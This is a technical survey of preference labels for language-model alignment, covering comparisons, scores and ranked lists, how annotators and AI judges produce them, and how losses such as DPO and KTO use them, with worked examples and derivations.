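# Pairwise, pointwise and ranked preference labels: which kind suits which alignment loss

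## Three kinds of preference label and what each one records

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The model can then continue a document but often fails to follow an instruction, so developers train it further. They give it a *prompt*, which is the text of a question or request, and the model writes a *response*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with example responses. Preference training usually comes next and instead uses judgements of the model's responses, made by a person or by another AI model standing in for one. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert examples, since most people can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one.

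Preference labels come in three kinds. A *comparison* records that one response to a prompt (the chosen one) beat another (the rejected one). A *pointwise label* judges a single response, either with a binary verdict, desirable or undesirable, or with a score. A *ranked list* puts three or more responses to the same prompt in order. One project may collect all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The labelers also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked binary flags for faults such as violent content. The team used the rankings for training, and the scores and flags to help evaluate the finished models.

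### The shared objective and the two routes to it

The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$. It gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A frozen copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT, serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Much of preference training starts from one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

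$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the *log-ratio* $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model adds $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07, to the penalty each time the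 policy generates it.

The penalty is there because the reward is an estimate. A learned reward is accurate only on text resembling the text behind it, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses with a high estimated reward and little merit. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-reward answers. (Some methods drop the reference model and restrain the policy in other ways, but most of the losses in this field keep it.)

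We can't observe $r$ directly, so we have to infer it from people's labels. One way is to train a *reward model*, a separate network that assigns a number to a prompt and response, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. Ouyang and colleagues did this by training a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then tuning the policy against it with a KL penalty at every token. Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

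The other route skips the separate reward model and defines the loss directly on the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this for comparisons, replacing the reward with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratios. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does it for labels that mark a response as desirable or undesirable. Neither method needs to sample new responses from the policy during training. On both routes, the labels are the only new evidence about $r$, so it matters what each kind of label leaves out.

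### Four responses with known rewards

Suppose that one prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. In real work these numbers stay hidden, and most methods simply assume that something like them lies behind people's choices. Suppose also, for now, an annotator who never makes a mistake. The same four responses then give four quite different datasets:

- **Comparisons:** A ≻ B, A ≻ C, A ≻ D, B ≻ C, B ≻ D, C ≻ D, where ≻ means "preferred to".
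- **Binary labels**, with the cut between good and bad at 0.75: A desirable, B desirable, C undesirable, D undesirable.
- **Scores:** A 2.0, B 1.0, C 0.5, D −1.0.
- **Ranked list:** A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D.

With a perfect annotator, a ranked list of four responses and the six comparisons between them hold the same information. A ranking of $K$ responses expands into $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so the InstructGPT labelers' rankings gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Separate comparisons can't always be turned back into a ranking. Six separate judgements can come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and only 24 of those fit an ordering of four items. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An annotator who fills in a ranked list cannot record a cycle, even if the underlying preferences contain one.

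The binary labels determine four of the six orderings, because A and B are above the cut and C and D are below it. They don't rank A against B or C against D. They also don't reflect the size of the gaps, since B and C, the closest pair at half a point apart, get opposite labels, while C and D, three times as far apart, get the same one. Moving the cut from 0.75 to 0.4 would make C desirable without any change in C itself.

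### The prompt offset

A second prompt might be a harder question on which every answer contains a serious error. Its four responses have rewards 3 lower: −1.0, −2.0, −2.5 and −4.0. The six comparisons and the ranked list stay the same, but each score drops by 3. All four binary labels are now "undesirable" because even the best response has a reward below 0.75.

The *prompt offset* is the amount by which all the rewards for a prompt move together. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal it, however many are collected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about comparisons, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding an amount $f(x)$ to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, because $f(x)$ cancels in the subtraction.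 Rafailov and colleagues state the result more generally, for rankings as well as pairs, under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists.

Because of this gap in the evidence, a reward model trained on comparisons is "not an absolute measurement device", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's output so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average before reinforcement learning began. This shift fixes one constant for the whole dataset, not one for each prompt, so an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt is still not necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.4 on another.

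How much does the loss matter? For the objective above, with exact optimization, not at all. The policy that maximizes it has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset multiplies every term for that prompt by the same factor, and $Z(x)$ divides it out again. Let the reference model give each of the four responses a probability of one quarter, and set $\beta = 1$. The best policy then writes A about 61% of the time, B 22%, C 14% and D 3%, on the first prompt and on the second alike. A policy has to write something, and how bad its options are as a group does not change which of them it should favour.

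That argument covers only the ideal solution of one objective, and there are at least two reasons to want the offset anyway. First, a developer may need to know whether the best available answer is good enough to show to a user, which no number of comparisons among the four answers can establish. Second, some losses measure each response against a fixed level. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset, and so agree on every comparison probability and on the best policy, can still assign different values to the responses when that level is held fixed. On the paper's account of human judgement, comparisons therefore miss something that people care about. The theorem does not establish whether including the offset improves a policy trained on a finite dataset, which is an empirical question.

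Pairwise labels can record a little about absolute quality if the annotation form lets annotators reject both responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so poor that picking a winner would be pointless. The team then excluded those judgements, which was reasonable for a preference dataset but removed the only information about absolute quality that the comparisons had captured.

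### Order, offset and size of gap

Labels can also lose the size of a gap. One comparison between A and D, which are 3 points apart, looks the same as one between B and C, which are half a point apart. Repeating the comparison reveals the difference if annotators are noisy in the way that Bradley-Terry assumes, because about 95 in a hundred would choose A over D and only about 62 would choose B over C. Most datasets have far fewer than a hundred judgements per pair, so some projects ask annotators to grade the strength of each preference, for instance from "slightly better" to "much better".

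| Label | Order | Prompt offset | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Yes, for the two responses | No | Not from one judgement; roughly from many |
| Binary label | Only across the cut | Coarsely: which side of the cut | No |
| Score | Yes, apart from ties | Yes, if annotators share a scale | Yes, as finely as the scale allows |
| Ranked list | Yes, for the whole list | No | Not from one list |

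Scores are the only labels in this table that record all three, but real scores are less precise than the ones in the example. The example's annotator reports 0.5 and 1.0 exactly, while a real one uses a scale with five or seven steps, on which B and C could easily get the same score. Wang and colleagues had annotators both score and compare the same pairs of responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Scores also depend on annotators using the scale in the same way. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, warn that experts may score similar responses inconsistently, and a model fitted to absolute scores then learns from the inconsistency too. If one annotator scores every response 1 point lower than another would, the scores on their prompts differ by an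 offset that comes from the annotators and not from the responses. This harshness doesn't affect comparisons, because they don't record offsets, including real ones.

### Label shape and loss shape

Training losses are described with the same words as labels, so the two are easy to confuse. A *pairwise* loss depends only on differences between the rewards of two responses. A *pointwise* loss has a separate term for each response, and a *listwise* loss depends on a whole list at once. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies DPO as pairwise, and several other methods as pointwise because they push the chosen response up and the rejected response down without regard to the gap between them.

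We can use the two prompts to test whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. Take the comparison B ≻ C, and suppose that the model in training already assigns both responses their true rewards. A simple pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_B - r_C)$, equals 0.47 on both prompts. A simple pointwise loss on the same pair, $-\log\sigma(r_B) - \log\sigma(-r_C)$, rises from 1.29 on the first prompt to 2.21 on the second. On the second prompt, B's reward is −2.0, and the term for B pushes it upward because B was the chosen response. The pointwise loss therefore depends on the offset, but the comparison contains no information about the offset, so the level towards which the loss pushes B comes from the formula rather than the data.

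This also happens when people train KTO on comparisons. KTO's loss is pointwise and its natural data are binary labels, but the standard academic datasets hold pairs. For their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore split each pair, labelling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable, which turned $n$ comparisons into $2n$ labels. They describe the assumption behind this as naive. On the second prompt, the split would label A desirable because A ≻ B, although A's reward of −1.0 is well below the cut and an annotator judging A alone would have called it undesirable. The split is now routine enough that the *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's library for training language models, lists a ready-made function for it.

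The reverse mismatch, a pairwise loss on labels that began as scores, occurs when DPO is used with UltraFeedback, a widely used training set of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all scored by GPT-4. DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues constructed them to train the chat model Zephyr-7B in *Zephyr* (2023). *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes their rule, which takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. In the example, the rule always chooses A and rejects B, C or D with equal probability, so it keeps only one of the six possible comparisons. This removes the offset, and DPO trains on A ≻ B and A ≻ D as though the two were equally clear, although the gaps in GPT-4's scores differed.

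## How answers change when annotators rate, compare or rank

Converting scores into pairs, as Tunstall and colleagues did for Zephyr, assumes that an annotator who scores A above B would also pick A when comparing the two directly. That is true of the perfect annotator in the four-response example, but human and AI annotators often contradict their own scores, because rating, comparing and ranking are prone to different errors.

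### Rating one response at a time

An annotator who rates sees a prompt and one response and picks a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. With no other response to compare it to, the annotator has to remember what earned a 4 earlier in the session. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), a statistical study, notes that one evaluator's bias can also change over time. In its experiments on a variety of tasks, individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. But one score on a 100-point scale can hold far more information than one choice between two options. The paper concludes that comparisons give more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough.

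Scores can also hide real differences between responses. If most responses are decent, most of them get one of two or three values, and many tie. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports this problem with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted a model to put more weight on particular values. Comparisons detected the change, with win rates of 55–65%, but the strength of the adjustment explained less than 3% of the variation in scores from 0 to 10. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried several scales and found that AI scores matched human ones best on a scale of 0 to 5.

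### Comparing two responses

An annotator who compares two responses reads them together, so the annotator's harshness no longer matters, but the order of the responses may affect the label. Having to choose may affect it too, because if the form has no tie option, an annotator without a preference must still pick a response, and the dataset records that pick as a preference.

The order of responses seems to affect people's choices fairly little. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a 5.1% difference in preference in favour of the second response, though some of that may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Order affects AI judges much more, and not in a consistent direction. On the data in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet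 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found a bias towards the first response. Its judges picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. On average, they kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. The size of the effect also varies widely between judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which AI models chose between texts, and the share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

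Response order can also distort measurements of how well an AI annotator agrees with humans. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that agreement rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the human-preferred response came second instead of first. The common remedy is to ask every question twice, with the responses swapped, and record a tie if the annotator's choice changes.

### Ranking a list

Annotators who rank must consider more responses at once. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) describes how annotators ordered four responses by quality for part of the training data of PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. InstructGPT's labelers sometimes ordered nine. Annotators may tire when ordering lists that long, particularly in the middle, where neighbouring responses may differ very little, but direct measurements of this fatigue for language-model responses are hard to find.

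The order in which responses are listed can affect how they are ranked. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human users with AI models simulating users, each ranking four responses. With no position effect, the response in each position would be ranked best 25% of the time. One kind of simulated user ranked the first-listed response best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%, while another kind did so in 44.9% and 7.2%. Position effects were far weaker among human users.

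The order of two responses in a list may also depend on the other responses, which can't happen in a single comparison. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D should leave A and B in the same order. When the replaced response was in last place, the 8-billion-parameter model reversed A and B in 10.5% of samples and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.1%. When it was in first place, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%.

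### One set of responses, two protocols

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses agree. They used Alpaca-7B to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated 24,600 responses from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. Human workers compared a sample of 500 pairs and rated the 1,000 responses in them individually, with four people judging each item. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s tie) and checked these against the direct comparisons.

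The two matched for 40.6% of the human pairs and 42.0% of GPT-3.5's, so they disagreed for about 60% in both cases. The human results, as percentages of the 500 pairs, look like this:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Ratings: response 1 higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Ratings: response 2 higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

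In only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% + 6.4%), one response got the higher rating and the other won the comparison. Another 45.0% had a tie under one protocol and a winner under the other, so ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement. Both protocols picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs. They picked the same winner in about 66% of these (27.3% of all pairs), compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

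Ties also arose in different ways. With ratings, two responses tied when they happened to get the same score, without anyone judging them equal. This was likely because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, which leaves only 5, 6 and 7. In the human comparisons, annotators chose a tie deliberately, and the form carried the note "Use Sparingly" beside that option. GPT-3.5's prompt allowed only two answers, and the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded "equal" when the answer changed, which happened in 47.1% of its comparisons. They describe the model as hedging, but these ties show only that its answer changed when the responses were swapped.

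### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the 60% disagreement between ratings and comparisons would have appeared even if the researchers had asked the same question twice. The human experiment can't fully separate the protocol's effect from ordinary disagreement between annotators, because 13 people did the ratings and a different 13 did the comparisons. As a benchmark, Bansal, Dang and Grover checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since the table pools three people's answers, which should be steadier than one person's. Still, people who compared agreed with people who rated about as well as they agreed with each other, so the 60% figure overstates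 the protocol's effect.

The two responses were rated 1.58 points apart on average when ratings and comparisons picked the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when they picked different winners. One person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, so raters differed from each other almost as much as the responses did.

More recent work also finds that people's overall preferences are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. The team found "slightly better" answers so unreliable that it used only "much better" ones to test its models. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters agreed on the better response 62.1% of the time but on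 specific attributes of the responses 92.3% of the time. These were 23 selected cases, so the exact gap means little, but it fits the idea that raters notice the same features and weigh them differently.

Reported agreement rates also depend heavily on how ties are handled, so studies can report different rates for equally consistent annotators. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on 66–76% of all items and on 82–91% of the items that neither judge called a tie. The corresponding human figures, which it cites from earlier work, are about 63% and 81%. *LLMAdBench* (2026) warns that differences in how often judges call ties also shift chance-corrected agreement.

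Some of the written explanations that Bansal, Dang and Grover collected for 50 instructions suggest that rating and comparing also lead people to value different things. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and wording, and neither response followed the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the longer one, which told a story about two people and an orange, and one of the two called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the responses separately checked them against the rules and gave the story a 2 and the other response a 4. This example shows how the two methods can favour different qualities, but it doesn't establish a general direction. The paper's abstract reports the reverse pattern, in which raters favoured dense responses and comparers favoured accuracy.

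The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which annotators saw both responses and scored each one. The order implied by these scores disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Scoring the responses side by side therefore did not reproduce the separate ratings, although here too some of the disagreement must be noise.

### The evaluation protocol can pick the winner

Developers also have to choose between ratings and comparisons when they test the finished model. Bansal, Dang and Grover trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Evaluators then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

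When people compared the responses, a random pick from the 64 beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained reward model's pick won 39.2% of the time, and the comparison-trained model's pick won 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model improved on the random pick by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3, so the comparison-trained model went from leading by about six points to trailing by less than one. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator.

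The two reward models also had different losses, an obvious confound, since one was trained by regression on the scores and the other with a pairwise loss. An appendix reports a control in which the ratings were converted into pairs and both reward models were trained with the pairwise loss. The model trained on real comparisons still led when evaluated by comparison, 47.3% to 45%, and still trailed when evaluated by rating, 42.0% to 46%. Gaps of this size on 553 instructions could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that the labels caused the difference, not the loss. Teams commonly train on comparisons and test only with comparisons, and they should expect this to make their models look better than a test with ratings would.

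### What the labels cost

Collecting 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 cost $150, or about 0.6 cents each, while 46,500 comparisons cost $600, or about 1.3 cents each. Nearly all of the difference comes from judging every pair in both orders, since a single query cost about the same for either method. At these rates, rating five responses to a prompt cost roughly 3 cents, while comparing all ten pairs of them cost roughly 13 cents.

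The researchers paid human annotators $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, or about 17 cents per judgement. They don't give separate times for the two tasks. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* cites earlier findings that people compare more easily or quickly than they score, but those findings predate chatbots, and reading two long answers takes longer than reading one. For an AI annotator, a prompt with two responses is also longer and, according to *Direct Advantage Regression*, harder to handle.

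### AI judges and irrelevant features

So far, comparisons look more sensitive than ratings and, at least for people, not obviously less reliable. The main experiments of Tripathi and colleagues show how that sensitivity can be a drawback when the annotator is an AI model. They tested the effect of an assertive tone, inflated vocabulary or flattery. These are *distractors*, meaning features unrelated to the criterion in the judge's instructions.

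In one experiment, four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models. Another model then rewrote each losing response to add one of three distractors, such as an assertive tone, and was told to keep the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. For example, one question asks how many people boarded a bus, and the original response wrongly answers 15 instead of 38. The assertive version calls it "indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". When the four models judged the pairs again, their comparisons flipped to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, and their scores did so in about 9%. The three distractors were about equally effective, and the larger judges were no more resistant.

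This result alone leaves two other explanations possible. A rewrite might really improve an answer, and scores might hold steady only because they are too coarse to react to anything. A second experiment largely addresses both. It uses 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". The researchers generated responses that obeyed every rule, with and without distractors, and told the judges to consider only the rules, so the right answer was always a tie. Depending on the judge, scores tied in 85–93% of cases and comparisons in 2–7%, although the judges could choose a tie when comparing.

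The researchers then produced responses that broke one, two or three of the rules. With plain wording, both protocols generally identified the response that followed the rules, so the scores evidently reflected quality. Making the rule-breaking response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of the comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of the scores. In a further test, assertive rewrites of the answers from the three lowest-ranked models moved those models well up a leaderboard based on comparisons, with smaller shifts on one based on scores.

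Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for judging instruction-following and correctness, and consider comparisons a poor fit for data in which most preferences are weak. They don't name a task for which comparisons are better, though they accept that a response scored in isolation "may lack comparative information", which makes subtle differences hard to see. This mattered in the experiment with adjusted values, where the aim was to measure a subtle difference and only comparisons found it. The study used only AI models as judges, so it didn't test whether people are as easily distracted when they compare responses.

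It may be possible to combine separate and comparative judgement. *The Comparative Trap* (2025) also finds that comparing amplifies AI judges' bias towards length and authority. Its method, PRePair, has the judge reason about each response separately before choosing between them. This improved results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs and beat purely separate judgements on MT-Bench. Another option is to collect scores and convert them into pairs for training. *AIR* (2025) tested several ways for an AI model to label four responses per instruction for DPO, and the best policies came from scoring each response alone with a simple prompt and then forming pairs.

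### Comparing responses to different prompts

All the comparisons above put two responses to one prompt side by side, which is why they can't reveal the prompt offset. Nothing prevents an annotator from comparing answers to different prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the probability of preferring the first is then

$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big),$$

and adding $f(x_1)$ to one reward and $f(x_2)$ to the other changes the result unless the two amounts happen to be equal. Enough comparisons of this kind would fix the offsets of all the prompts relative to each other, leaving a single unknown constant for the whole dataset. In the running example, the best answer to the hard prompt has a reward of −1.0 and C on the first prompt has 0.5. C should win about 82% of the time, even though C lost to A and B on its own prompt and the other answer beat all its rivals.

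*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna et al., 2025) found that people can compare responses to different prompts. The responses were summaries of Reddit posts and replies to requests for help, and annotators chose which of two better answered its own prompt. In some pairs, both responses had won, or both had lost, when annotators compared each with another response to the same prompt. Human and AI annotators still preferred one response in 71% of these pairs. For instance, one losing reply suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin, and another declined to offer a chili recipe. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

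Other pairs matched an earlier winner with an earlier loser. The earlier winner failed to win again in 48% of these pairs, with the loser winning 19% and 28% ending in ties (figures are rounded). The researchers take this as evidence that preferences depend on context. But the prompt offset would also produce such reversals without anyone changing their mind, and so would ordinary noise. The experiment doesn't separate these three explanations. The task was also somewhat harder on the summaries, where agreement between people fell from 69% within a prompt to 62% across prompts. On the requests for help, agreement barely changed, from 70.1% to 68.8%.

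To train on these labels, the team adapted DPO's loss to take pairs from different prompts. On the summaries, an even mix of cross-prompt and same-prompt comparisons beat DPO on same-prompt comparisons alone by 4.2 points of win rate, with the same total amount of data. GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so this test is open to the same bias as the earlier evaluations. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise found that reward models learned more from cross-prompt comparisons, and that the benefit was greatest when the responses to each prompt were very similar. Its annotator was simulated by a reward model whose scores the researchers treated as the truth, and which could compare any two answers without difficulty. People may not be able to do this when the prompts have little in common. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues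 give the example of comparing a response about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. An annotator may end up judging the requests instead of the answers, so they suggest pairing only prompts that are reasonably similar.

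## Pairwise comparisons and losses built on differences

Most pairwise losses compare two responses to the same prompt. For DPO this is a mathematical requirement, which comes from the way its loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Written out with exponentials, the probability of preferring $y_1$ under that model is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

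In the four-response example, A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 1.0, so A beats B with probability $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$. D has a reward of −1.0, so A beats D with probability $\sigma(3.0) = 0.953$. Each extra point of difference in reward multiplies A's odds of winning by $e$, so those odds are about 2.7 to 1 when A is compared with B and 20 to 1 when it is compared with D.

This is a strong assumption about people, because among three responses, the win probabilities for any two pairs determine the third. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which one response beats a second 60% of the time and the second beats a third 70% of the time, so the first must beat the third about 78% of the time. Annotators' preferences don't have to follow this rule, and no set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, in which the third response would usually beat the first.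 Most reward models are also built on this assumption.

### From the best policy to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. This policy, $\pi^*$, gives each response a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Usually we would know the reward and look for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relationship round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

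$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute from the probabilities that both models assign to a response, but the second is hard because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, $\log Z$ is 1.11. The best policy gives A a probability of 61%, so A's log-ratio is 0.89, and adding $\log Z$ to that recovers A's reward of 2.0. On the harder prompt, where every reward is 3 lower, the log-ratios stay the same and $\log Z$ falls to −1.89, so the whole prompt offset is in the $Z$ term.

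Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. When both responses answer the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The last step is to replace the unknown best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and choose its parameters to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The *implicit reward* of a response, written $\hat r_\theta$, is $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the policy in training. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

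$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset.

This is why DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. With a single response there is nothing to subtract, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ stays in the equation. With responses to two different prompts, the difference between their $Z$ terms stays. In the example, that difference is 3.0 points, as large as the gap between A and D.

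Rafailov and colleagues also proved that dropping the $Z$ term doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

### The gradient and its weight

For one pair, a training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

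The terms in the bracket raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, weights each pair by the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards. The weight is 0.73 if the rejected response is ahead by 1 point, 0.27 if the chosen response is ahead by 1 point, and 0.05 if the chosen response is ahead by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are still in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

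At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 point requires a difference of 10 between the log-ratios, so training must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to token probabilities can achieve this, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). For a response of 300 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 3% is enough.

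The weight measures change from the reference model and does not depend on which response that model already favoured. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even when the rejected response was a million times less likely than the chosen one.

When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss stops widening the implicit reward gap at a finite value. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and 27 prefer B. The opposing pushes balance when $\sigma$ of the gap reaches 0.73, at a gap of about 1, which is the true difference. With only one label per pair, nothing opposes the push toward the preferred response, and its weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

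### How both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so many policies have the same loss. For the comparison A ≻ D, one policy might write A 50% of the time, D 10%, and something else 40%, while another might write A 5% of the time, D 1%, and something else 94%. Both have 5 to 1 odds of A over D, so their DPO loss on this pair is the same, even though the second policy writes the response that annotators chose only a tenth as often. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this *likelihood underdetermination*. Adding comparisons with B and C would not remove it, because a language model can write far more responses than any dataset contains.

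A chosen response should sometimes become less likely. Whether the drop is good depends on which responses gain the probability. In the example, B beats both C and D, but the best policy produces it 22% of the time, down from 25%, because A is better than B.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The researchers used prompts that gave a statement and asked the model to agree or disagree in one word. They fine-tuned three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability went to harmless variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or a space in front. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No"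 to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

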